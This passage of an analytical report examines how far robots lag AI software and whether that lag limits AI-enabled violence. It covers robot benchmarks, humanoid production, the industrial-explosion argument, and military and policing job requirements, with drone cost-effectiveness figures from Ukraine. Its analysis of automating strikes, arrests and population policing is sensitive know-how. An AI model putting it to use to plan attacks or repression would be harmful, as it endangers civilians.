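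Astra may need very few examples too. Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video. Astra then copied the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. Generalist and Skild had already shown in August that their specialised robot models could learn a task from one demonstration. Physical Intelligence needed hundreds of demonstrations for turning a sock inside out. If learning from one demonstration works widely, developers won't need hundreds for each chore.

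The main obstacle is speed. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to decide on its next movement. Another general model, Claude Opus 5, took seven minutes to uncover a bowl and put a block in it, whereas a specialised model took seven seconds. Slow control of an arm only wastes time, but it makes a walking robot fall over. Berman and colleagues calculate that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the general models they tested could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. When Astra was allowed to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, it lasted five seconds, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

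Roboticists disagree about whether this rules out general models as controllers. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too big to run on board, so a robot would be helpless if its connection failed. Developers could instead have a large model give instructions to a small one such as π0, which computes a second of movement in 73 milliseconds.

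Some of the delay also comes from the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that Robocurve let Astra adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once. Astra's success rate at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten to ten in ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the computing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. That is still expensive, because $12.72 pays for 25 minutes of human labour at $30 an hour, and a person can stand up three bottles in a few seconds.

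The models have kept improving. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine general models write code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The original Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. All nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put five dishes in the rack. The models could not reliably use the robot's fingers, so every successful attempt to shelve a box involved squeezing it between the palms.

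### AI that does the robotics research

General models could also speed up the research that produces better robot policies. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents ran experiments on as many as eight robot stations. To help prepare each task, people supplied a few minutes of successful and failed examples, and the agents wrote software to score each attempt and put the objects back. The agents then worked alone, reading research papers, changing the training code, watching what went wrong and copying methods from one another. Eight robots learned to insert pins into 4 mm holes almost perfectly in about 40 minutes, while a single robot needed more than an hour and a half.

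This removes the need for an attendant to reset the scene after every attempt. The headline success rate of 99%, however, allows up to eight retries. If every attempt were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight attempts. Going from one robot to eight made another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, only about 2.5 times faster, because robots stood idle while the agents read each other's results. All three AI agents tested solved that task in simulation, but two failed on a real robot.

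Other researchers use AI to do more of the work before the robot starts. *Robotics Harness Optimization* describes coding agents that write control programs in advance, without human demonstrations. The finished programs succeeded 70% of the time with no further changes. An earlier system queried a language model up to 66 times during each attempt, and its success rate fell from 68% to 24% when it could not revise its code. Astra has turned camera recordings of a real scene into a working simulation, including estimates of the objects' physical properties. Programmers would otherwise build such simulations by hand, so this could make it much cheaper for robots to practice in simulation.

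### Why it could take years or decades

*RoboDojo* also provides some of the best evidence for a long lag. When Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting and clutter in some of the simulated scenes, the scores of the five policies that had done best in ordinary scenes fell by 67% to 93%. On tasks that tested whether a policy could follow freely worded instructions, every policy succeeded less than 2% of the time, while human operators managed 80%. On longer tasks, the best policy reached 15% and people reached 74%.

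The real robots had uneven skills. π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never plugged in a charger, hung up mugs or put the cap on a pen. These tasks are short, and a household job involves many of them in a row.

Reliability could take longer than a first success. Astra's 95% at putting a block in a bowl means one failure in 20 attempts. Reaching one failure in 1,000, roughly the best estimate for warehouse picking, means cutting the failure rate 50-fold, or halving it 5.6 times. How long that takes depends on the pace:

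- If the failure rate halves every four months, about as fast as METR's time horizon for software was doubling in 2024, it takes just under two years.
- If it halves every 20 months, the pace METR estimated for Tesla's driving system, it takes more than nine years.

Nobody has shown which pace robots that handle objects will follow. The slower pace, that of self-driving cars, is a reasonable warning because driving is also a physical task in which the last rare failures matter most. It may be too pessimistic for jobs where mistakes do little harm and the robot can try again.

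The lag would probably last decades only if there were a further obstacle. Brooks, for example, claims that dexterity depends on a sense of touch that nobody knows how to record. For tasks that a robot can do by sight in a place arranged for it, the evidence points to a lag of a few years. For tasks in a stranger's house, where the robot has to search drawers and pockets by touch, the evidence is consistent with anything from several years to well over a decade.

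### How many humanoids there are

There are still very few humanoid robots. In 2025 the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000, and all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500, according to Vision of Humanity's summary of a commentary by Andreas Urbanski for the Royal United Services Institute. By comparison, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024.

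Few of the humanoids do ordinary work. More than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in the Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that humanoids have improved sharply in the past couple of years. At RoboCup, a robot football competition, they now fall less often, and teams can run them without people following them. But he said they are rarely the right choice for a practical job today, because a wheeled robot is steadier and simpler to control.

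Price is becoming less of an obstacle. The Economist article reports that the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect a shift towards smaller models, such as the child-sized G1, which costs around $13,500. But prices have fallen for similar machines too. Ludovic Righetti of New York University, whose laboratory keeps a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, says an equivalent now costs around $50,000. Cheap motors developed for consumer drones and better batteries developed for electric cars have helped lower prices.

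Suppose manufacturers start from 10,000 humanoids a year in 2025, slightly below what Unitree and AgiBot sold that year. Output would have to grow 100-fold to reach a million a year. That would take about 6.6 years (log₂ 100) if output doubled every year, or about 4.2 years (log₃ 100) if it tripled. Counting whole calendar years, annual output would first pass a million in 2032 if it doubled each year, in 2030 if it tripled, and in 2037 if it grew by 50%.

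If production doubled every year, factories would have made about 2.5 million humanoids by the end of 2032, half of them in that final year. At the end of 2029, the total would be only about 310,000. An assessor might then conclude that robots were still scarce, although the total would be eight times as large three years later.

Growth may not be so steady. In his debate with Cotra, Lee points out that a delivery-robot company he wrote about had machines that worked well six years ago, and although it has grown a lot since, its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks the company needed more reliable robots that were easier to repair, rather than a major hardware breakthrough, and that its profits were too small to pay for rapid expansion. Cotra and Lee also discuss Waymo, which already has working driverless taxis but still needs years to build up its fleet. Customers will buy a million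 humanoids a year only if the robots do enough useful work to justify their price, so slow progress in skill would also limit how many are sold.

### Motors, magnets and gears

A shortage of parts could limit production even if demand is high. Most robot joints need an electric motor with strong permanent magnets, and gears that turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. The humanoid in the DoorMan tests had 43 joints, including those in its hands, so a million such robots would need 43 million motors if each joint had its own.

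Factories can make small motors on that scale. Ukraine produced nearly five million drones in 2025, and if each had four propellers, they needed almost 20 million motors. A robot's joint is harder to make because it usually needs gears, while a drone's motor usually turns its propeller directly. Only a small number of specialist companies make compact gears precise enough for robot joints, and Japanese firms have long been in the lead. New suppliers can enter the business, and designers can use motors that need less gearing, but both changes take time.

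Magnets are a more political problem. China makes between 90% and 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot joints, according to Vision of Humanity, and it has tightened export controls on rare-earth minerals since 2025. A magnet shortage could delay robots in the United States or Europe by years while hardly affecting China. A government that relies on the lag for its safety needs to estimate how long the lag will last in the country with the best supply of parts.

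Robots also have to last long enough to be worth making. Reflex, an American manufacturer, wants the wires in its robots to withstand at least 20 million bends. A hand that closes 2.6 million times a year would take about seven and a half years to reach that number. If the wires lasted only a tenth as long, owners would have to replace them every nine months, and part of each year's output of wires would go into repairs.

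### Robots that build robots

Production could grow much faster if robots supplied the labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example by telling an inexperienced mechanic how to do each step of a repair. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
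2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. With today's physical technology and AI that can do all mental work, they estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Much smaller and faster machines build things with atomic precision. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for output that doubles every week. This is by far the most speculative stage.

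AI-directed human labour greatly weakens the argument that the lag provides safety, because it needs no skilled robots. A state could use it to expand weapons production while robots still struggled with household tasks such as laundry.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar doubling time for fully automated industry by a different method. Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. With only one industry, the fastest possible growth rate would be *g* = (1 − *a*)/*b*, where *a* is the value of inputs and equipment used up to make a dollar's worth of output, and *b* is the value of the equipment needed to produce a dollar's worth a year. If, for illustration, *a* were 0.5 and *b* were 0.72, *g* would be 0.69, and output would double in one year. Binder does the equivalent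 calculation for all the industries together and finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for the time it takes to build factories.

Today's economy can't grow like that because nobody can manufacture workers. An extra factory is of little use without people to run it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots could do the work, each year's output could go into more robots, power stations and machine tools. A robot could also pay for itself quickly. In Binder's hypothetical example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it recovers its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A robot working at a quarter of a person's speed would need about six months.

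Growth would start slowly because little of the necessary equipment exists. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles about four years after suitable AI arrives, then again two years later. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Going from 10,000 to ten million in five years would take two doublings a year. The faster of the two usual assumptions for an economy that only copies itself is one doubling a year, so the higher rate depends on investors moving a large share of existing industry into robots.

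This argument depends on when AI can do the physical work. Binder assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs demand real-time control and an understanding of space. People have handled radioactive material and performed surgery through remote-controlled machines, so competent control can get skilled work out of imperfect hardware. The human operators' perfect scores in *RoboDojo* support this. But Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts with a puzzle piece, which is evidence against assuming that AI skilled at office work will soon be skilled with objects. Binder would say that Astra is not yet the kind of AI he means, but the result shows that his timeline may start later than a forecast about office work suggests.

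Critics also object that robots may never be able to do some tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the other 19 to robots, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But if robots couldn't do a quarter of the work, output could grow only fourfold. Binder also assumes that workers can retrain and move to where they're still needed, but a laid-off lorry driver can't quickly become a specialist in repairing chip-making machines.

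Lee's examples suggest that companies may take a long time to adopt even robots that work. Binder accepts that adoption could take years but considers this delay small compared with the uncertainty about when the AI will arrive, which could be in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen at all. But a few years of slow adoption could matter more than anything else in the model to a government that wants to know whether it has five years or ten to pass a law.

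Natural resources look like a weaker objection. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would hardly slow growth, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would still double in about two years. Regulation could slow growth much more. Binder expects that if one country bans the robots, another will build them and grow richer. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments that lost the race to develop advanced AI could still win the race to build up industry.

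Counts of humanoids could miss much of this growth. *Toward deep automation* argues that it is naive to picture advanced factories full of humanoid robots that use their hands. Binder likewise expects robot arms, self-driving excavators and machines with built-in tools. A factory that makes drones or ammunition could therefore become almost fully automated while humanoids remained rare and clumsy.

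### What the forecasts cover

Forecasts about robots often seem to conflict because they describe different achievements. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts in the Economist article that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like it. People or other machines would still have to make the motors and chips. According to Robocurve's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, leading AI companies are aiming for general-purpose robotics by 2028. That date is a target rather than a forecast, and Robocurve sells the tests those companies would need.

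| Who | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gajewski | Less than two years from late 2026 | A robot that can assemble copies of itself |
| Robocurve, on Y Combinator | By 2028 | AI companies' target for general-purpose robotics |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | More likely than not within ten years | AI that can sustain itself without any human labour |
| Lee, in the same debate | Under 10% within 20 years | The same |
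| Goldberg | Not within ten years of 2025 | Humanoids that perform surgery or act as butlers |
| Binder | A few years after AI can do all mental work | Production of tens of millions of robots |

Many forecasts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can do, don't help estimate how long robots will lag because their definitions leave out physical work. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive. The weaker one requires a single AI system to pass tests of conversation, language and mathematics and play an old video game. The stricter one adds a robotics test, in which the system must assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Forecasters expect the stricter definition to be met some years later.

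The stricter question also has harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, so that delay doesn't measure the robotics lag. Assembling one model car is far easier than working in any house or factory. An assessor who reads "AGI by 2032" therefore needs to check whether the definition includes a robot, what the robot must do, and whether one success in a laboratory is enough.

Comparisons with the history of language models are even looser. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* likens today's robots to GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. ChatGPT followed less than four years later, but OpenAI had plenty of text to train it on and didn't have to build robots. The table includes no forecast of when a robot could search a stranger's house or restrain a person who fights back.

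### Signs that the lag is closing

The most useful sign that the lag is ending would be success at tasks and in places that the developer did not choose. On *RoboDojo*'s real robots, the best policy in July 2026 succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while people succeeded in 100%. If a policy passed 80% and kept most of its score when the lighting and clutter changed, transfer would no longer be the obstacle it is now. Completing tasks on Holson's second list, such as putting the cover on a duvet, would be stronger evidence if someone other than the developer supplied the objects.

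Companies could show whether their working robots are becoming more reliable by publishing how many hours the robots run between failures and how many robots one attendant looks after. One attendant for ten robots is already plausible in a warehouse, but it would be a large change in ordinary homes. A rise in the number of tasks robots do without remote help would be stronger evidence of reliability than a rise in the number of robots.

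For general models, the figure to watch is response time. A model that could fit the puzzle piece reliably but took minutes to do so would suit some factory jobs but very few police jobs. If developers made such a model fast enough to react to a moving person, or trained a small onboard model to do the same things, the lag could shrink within months using existing robots.

On the production side, what buyers do with the robots is more informative than total shipments. The lag in numbers would be closing if shipments kept doubling while the share going to entertainment, data collection and research fell well below 60%, and if customers ordered more robots after using their first ones for a year. Repeat military orders for ground robots would be a separate sign, since armies may accept failures that a factory would not. New magnet and gear plants outside China would show that manufacturers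 expect to sell far more robots, and would appear a few years before the robots did. The clearest warning of an industrial explosion would be a steady fall in the hours of human work needed to build each robot and its parts.

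## What each kind of force requires of a machine

A robot that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to carry ammunition or drop it. An assessor therefore has to check each job separately to test premise 2, that violence and coercive control at scale need the skills robots lag in.

The table below rates seven jobs. For navigation, manipulation and telling people apart, a high rating means the job demands a lot of the machine. For tolerance of failure, a high rating means the job is easier, because the owner can accept many failed attempts. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and assume that somebody is resisting.

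| Job | Navigation | Manipulation | Telling people apart | Tolerance of failure | Does teleoperation suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking from the air | Low | None | Medium for vehicles, high for people | High, if no bystanders are near | Yes, with about one pilot per drone |
| Guarding a line | Low | Low, if people service the machine | Low in a closed zone, high where civilians pass | Medium | Yes, while the connection holds |
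| Carrying supplies | Medium | Low, if people load and unload | Very low | High | Yes |
| Taking and holding ground | High | Medium to high | High | Medium | Partly |
| Searching a building | High | High | High | Low to medium | Partly |
| Arresting and detaining a person | Medium | Very high | Very high | Low | Barely |
| Policing a population over months | Medium | Low for watching, very high for arrests | Very high | Low | Only with a very large staff |

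### Why the ratings differ

*Striking from the air* needs the least physical skill, partly because the machine doesn't have to grasp anything. In Modern War Institute's *Aerial Drones Change How Wars Are Fought*, the US Army officer James Chaney explains that airspace is also open, and a pilot can usually see the few obstacles from a distance.

The difficult part is deciding whom to attack. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A drone's camera shows someone in a dark alley holding a long object. Software could probably learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than people can, because developers can collect pictures of both. Scharre called it a "super hard" problem to tell whether the person is an enemy fighter, because civilians in the area may carry rifles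 to protect themselves from bandits, and someone with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

*Guarding a line* can require almost no movement. A landmine does it without navigating or telling people apart, which is why *Automating the Kill Chain*, an article in the newsletter It Can Think, calls mines a crude autonomous weapon (a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action). A small drone is badly suited to the job because it usually has to land within an hour. A ground robot can stay longer, but it still needs people to service it. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a remote-controlled machine that reportedly held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times.

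*Carrying supplies* involves harder navigation, since mud, rubble and trenches stop wheeled and tracked vehicles. But RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says robots are much better suited to such support work than to infantry combat. People can load the vehicle at one end and unload it at the other, and a failed trip usually means losing the vehicle and its cargo. If the cargo is a wounded soldier, the driving is the same but failure is much less acceptable.

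*Taking and holding ground* requires soldiers to climb, jump and wade through obstacles that stop robots. They also dig, repair equipment, search prisoners and recognise when someone is trying to surrender. According to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, Ukraine still needs soldiers to hold ground, clear trenches and clear buildings in towns. Teleoperation helps only partly, because terrain and enemy jamming can break the radio link, and an operator can't dig with a machine that has no arms.

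*Searching a building* involves the same doors, stairs and drawers as the laptop example, and walls also weaken the radio link. The skill required depends on what the robot is looking for. A flying camera may be enough to find out whether a room is occupied, but finding a document requires opening and moving things without destroying them. An army may accept losing a robot in every second house, but police looking for a hostage can't accept many mistakes.

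No robot in the tests described earlier attempted to *arrest* anyone, so this rating is based on what the job involves. An officer has to hold a person who twists and pushes back, using enough force to control them but not enough to break an arm. That requires a sense of touch, quick reactions and a body that is safe to be near, all of which are weak points of current robots. Teleoperation adds delay and usually removes the operator's sense of touch.

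However, a threat can replace much of the physical skill an arrest requires. If an armed machine orders someone to walk to a police van and they obey, nobody has to grab them. The "very high" rating for manipulation applies to people who refuse, faint or hide. Detention is easier to automate than arrest because the state can design the building to suit the machines, as warehouse owners do for picking robots. Doors can lock electronically and meals can arrive through hatches, though somebody still has to deal with illness and fights.

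*Policing a population over months* means doing many of these jobs repeatedly, so small error rates produce large numbers of errors. Suppose cameras check each of a million residents once a day and wrongly flag one in 1,000. That produces 1,000 false alarms a day, or about 180,000 in six months. This job has a low tolerance of failure in the table because people have less reason to obey if obeying doesn't keep them safe. The tolerance would be higher for governments that rule by random terror, as some have.

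Teleoperation is possible here but takes a lot of labour. There are 168 hours in a week, so one robot on constant patrol needs 4.2 operators working 40 hours each. A force of 10,000 such robots would need 42,000 operators, any of whom could refuse an order. If the robots needed help only a tenth of the time, and calls for help were spread evenly, 4,200 operators would be enough.

To add a row to the table, an assessor should name the job, the place and the opponent, then identify the hardest requirement and check whether a person could meet it instead of the machine. Dispersing a crowd, for example, needs no manipulation, and a government that treats everyone in the street alike doesn't need to tell people apart either. Its requirements are therefore much closer to those of an air strike than to those of an arrest, although dispersing crowds and making arrests are both police work. The usual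 mistake is to rate a whole profession, such as "soldier" or "police officer", by its hardest or easiest task.

### When failure is cheap

Suppose a machine costs $500, succeeds in 30% of attempts and is lost every time. If attempts are independent, one success takes an average of 3.3 machines (1/0.3), which cost about $1,700. If destroying the target is worth $50,000 to the attacker, the expected gain from each attempt exceeds the machine's cost at any success rate above 1%.

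Now suppose a home robot also succeeds 30% of the time. A finished chore is worth $10 to the robot's owner, and each failure costs $5 in cleanup and broken plates. The owner then loses an average of 50 cents per attempt (0.3 × $10 − 0.7 × $5 = −$0.50), even if the robot itself was free.

A drone that misses a vehicle usually leaves the attacker free to try again, while a household robot that drops a stack of plates makes the chore longer. A hit is also worth 100 times the price of the drone, but a finished chore is worth very little. Military equipment can therefore be useful at a level of reliability that would keep a household product off the market.

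Actual figures are similar, although harder to interpret. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics while serving on a Ukrainian drone team. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that a sortie cost about $500 and that 43% of sorties hit the intended target, or roughly $1,160 per hit. The success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team had to decline. Dividing $500 by that lower rate would overstate the cost per hit, since a declined mission doesn't use up a drone.

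But a hit is not always worth much. Most of the team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already struck, and a mortar shell cost less than $100. Only a single-digit percentage of missions did something no other weapon could have. If that share was 5%, each such success cost $10,000. So an assessor should compare a cheap machine with the next best way of doing the job, as well as with the value of the target.

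A low success rate can be acceptable for more expensive weapons too. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia's Shahed attack drones cost $35,000 each and hit their targets less than 10% of the time. Each hit therefore costs over $350,000, yet the think tank rates the drones Russia's most cost-effective munition for long-range strikes.

The simple division also assumes that each machine fails independently of the others. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of Jajcay's sorties, and a jammer affects every radio-controlled drone in its area. Where the success rate falls to zero, sending more machines adds to the cost without producing any successes.

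### Failures that hurt someone else

The calculation so far counts only lost machines. If each attempt also has a probability *q* of harming a bystander or the attacker's own side, and the attacker counts that harm as a cost of *h*, the average cost per success becomes (*c* + *qh*)/*p*, where *c* is the price of the machine and *p* its success rate. If, again for illustration, the $500 machine has a 2% chance of causing such harm and *h* is $1 million, each success costs about $68,000 instead of $1,700, so the $50,000 target would no longer be worth attacking.

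An attacker who doesn't care about bystanders sets *h* at zero for them, which brings the figure back to $1,700. How much failure is tolerable therefore depends on the owner as well as the machine. A weapon too unreliable for a government that obeys the laws of war may be adequate for a terrorist group.

Even a ruthless owner has reason to avoid harming its own forces. Automated air defence has been in service since at least the 1980s. In Rodriguez's published highlights of the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre mentions that the US Patriot system was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Mines go on killing people for decades after a battle, including people on the side that laid them.

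### Russell's comparison with self-driving cars

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that lethal machines are easier to engineer than many civilian robots. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder, 2017), he said that a small antipersonnel drone would need to be only 90% reliable, and that "even 50 percent would be fine". He thought the necessary technology already existed and that a wartime crash programme would take less than two years. In evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), he again said that building such weapons was "considerably easier" than building self-driving cars.

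Experts disagreed widely about when lethal autonomous weapons would arrive. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Russell recalls that arms-control campaigners expected them in 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence considered some degree of autonomy "probably achievable now" in some scenarios. Russell has a reason to stress feasibility because he wants a treaty against antipersonnel autonomous weapons, but the campaigners who gave the longer estimate also wanted a ban.

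His comparison is sound for strikes from the air. A self-driving car has to share the road for thousands of hours with people it must not hit, while a single-use weapon makes one short trip through mostly empty space. Armies may still take time to deploy such weapons. Russell told the Lords committee that progress had been slow, partly because officials feared breaking the law. A commander who attacks a wedding by mistake may have acted in good faith, but one who launches a weapon already known to be unable to tell guests from fighters has chosen to use an indiscriminate weapon. *Automating the Kill Chain* reports that in 2026 people still remotely operated most of the combat robots in Ukraine.

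The 50% standard also leaves out most of what the law requires. Russell thinks a laboratory can test whether a weapon distinguishes between kinds of target, although small changes to an object have fooled image software. Markings on a plastic turtle, for example, made software identify it as a rifle. He sees no good way to test whether a machine can judge if an attack is necessary, or if the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain, since those judgements depend on the wider situation.

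Russell thinks autonomy matters most in attacks that use large numbers of drones. Human pilots are more effective for a few dozen drones, so a small group gains little from replacing them, but there would not be enough pilots for tens of thousands. If the drones were autonomous, the size of an attack would be limited by the buyer's money rather than by the number of people willing to take part. This reasoning does not apply to arrests or searches, where the machine has to succeed without killing anyone and a 50% success rate would be disastrous.

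### Scharre on command and coordination

Scharre agrees that armies could field far more machines without pilots, since 10,000 drones in the air now need about 10,000 people to fly them. But he told Rodriguez that he expects the dramatic change in *command and control* (how a military gathers information, makes decisions and coordinates its forces), "not actually in the physical technology".

Armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies largely because one person can direct only a few others. Scharre compares this to team sports, most of which have five to a dozen or so players a side. A football match with 100 players on each team and 50 balls would have to be organised completely differently. Networked machines could coordinate at that scale by sharing what they detect and dividing the work as events change. Ten thousand drones that cooperate would be much more effective than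 10,000 that each look for a target separately.

Better coordination can help even if the equipment stays the same. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (2025), Scharre cites the US advance on Baghdad in 2003. American bombing had disrupted Iraqi headquarters and radio links, so Iraqi commanders kept responding to positions that US troops had already left. He also cites AlphaZero, a program that beats people at chess using the same pieces they have.

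Planning, routing and intelligence analysis happen inside a computer, so the robotics lag doesn't hold them back. This weakens premise 2 in a way the table can't show. An army could use AI to move its existing soldiers and lorries faster without owning any robots. Scharre thinks even fairly narrow programs for logistics or communications would bring large advantages.

Chess is a poor guide to how far AI can go in military command. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a piece always goes where the player puts it, while a commander has to deal with false reports, broken radios and frightened people. Scharre accepts that AI systems often do badly outside their training data, and that nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like.

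Scharre expects isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, small swarms in 15 to 20, and, in perhaps 30 or 40, warfare too fast for people to manage its tactics. Military habits are the main obstacle. The US Air Force, for example, long had its drone pilots sit in mock cockpits wearing flight suits, while the army let enlisted operators use more automation on similar aircraft. A country at war has stronger reasons to change its habits, so it may reach these stages sooner. Physical limits remain in either case, because missiles take time to arrive and a ground invasion would still take days or longer. Scharre also expects some people to stay near the front, where short-range links to the robots are easier to protect.

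### Lindsay on why war is hard for AI

Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues against expecting much from military AI. Lindsay's reasoning is that AI makes predictions easy to produce, but they are useful only with good data and clear judgement about what to aim for. Businesses have both because they operate among stable institutions, such as technical standards, enforceable contracts and agreed goals. A ride-hailing company can automate its routing and billing because it has standard maps, millions of past trips and a simple measure of success. War breaks out where shared institutions have failed, and the enemy has a strong incentive to corrupt the data and act unpredictably.

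To test this, Lindsay takes eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for automating a task with machine learning. The conditions include well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of examples, clear feedback and a pattern that doesn't change quickly. War meets nearly all of them poorly. Lindsay thinks one condition, tolerance of error, is easier to meet in war because commanders accept that some bombs miss, though he excepts nuclear operations and hostage rescues. This agrees with Russell. Another condition is that the task needs no special dexterity or mobility, which rules out much of what soldiers do.

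Lindsay also revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on US missile defence. Parnas argued that engineers make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, and programmers used to fly out to ships to do so. A missile defence system would fight one war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand.

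The argument is strongest for taking ground and for high-level command, where each situation is new and people disagree about the goal. It is much weaker for a narrow task that an army repeats thousands of times, because each attempt produces data for the next. Cheap drones allow these repeated trials, which missile defence never had. Some of the eight conditions are also out of date. One excludes long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge, but general models have become far better at these since 2023.

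War can also lead a state to build the institutions that AI needs. War on the Rocks attributes the results of Ukraine's ground robots to common standards, shared data, trained operators and repair teams near the front, most of which Ukraine developed during the war. Lindsay was right that the machines depend on such support. He allows that armies can supply some of it themselves, and this case suggests they can do so within a few years, while fighting.

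Scharre and Lindsay agree more than their tone suggests. Both expect AI to bring early gains in logistics, administration and intelligence, but they differ over how much of combat will eventually see similar gains. Lindsay also predicts that armies using more AI will need more skilled people to maintain it.

By Lindsay's reasoning, AI is better suited to domestic repression than to war. An authoritarian state has identity registers, cameras, obedient agencies and a settled view of whom it considers an enemy, so it already has the data and judgement that war disrupts. He calls the combination of censorship, surveillance and internal security a "sweet spot" for political uses of AI. The registers and cameras would make it easier for a robot to tell people apart, one of the two hardest requirements for policing in the table. The other is manipulation, and better records don't give a robot the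 dexterity to take a resisting person out of their home.

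## What the war in Ukraine shows

If the ratings in the table of jobs are right, we would expect an army at war to use machines heavily for air strikes and supply runs, but rarely for taking ground or handling people. Ukraine is the best-documented test of this. Its army is short of soldiers, so it has good reason to give machines any job they can do.

Most of the figures come from the armies doing the fighting, and even one side's figures can conflict. In *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, Vivdych (2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of Russian ground robots since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November. If both figures measure the same thing, the count of over 4,000 for 2026 alone can't be higher than the total for nearly five years.

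### Aerial drones

Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and sends out about 9,000 a day, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study. Most are small and cheap, and a pilot steers them using video from an onboard camera. They mainly attack vehicles, positions and soldiers. Larger drones carry almost all the food, water and ammunition that reaches some of the most forward positions, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026).

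Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, found that every uncrewed system in the war in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting. Soldiers told Steckler that a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

Russell argues that a shortage of pilots limits drone attacks, but a state of Ukraine's size can evidently find enough pilots for an air war on this scale. If all 50,000 pilots were still serving, 9,000 launches a day would give each of them one flight every five or six days, though some have surely died or moved to other work, and some flights need several people. The shortage would matter more to a small group, or to an army that wanted to launch tens of thousands of drones at once.

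AI often assists the pilots. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that it was "in use virtually everywhere", though it made mistakes. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI assistance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remained imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells such assistance for $300 a drone. At the midpoints of those ranges, adding it to a $500 drone would cut the average cost of each drone that reaches its target from about $3,300 to about $1,100. The saving would be smaller for a skilled team such as Jajcay's, which hit its intended target in 43% of sorties.

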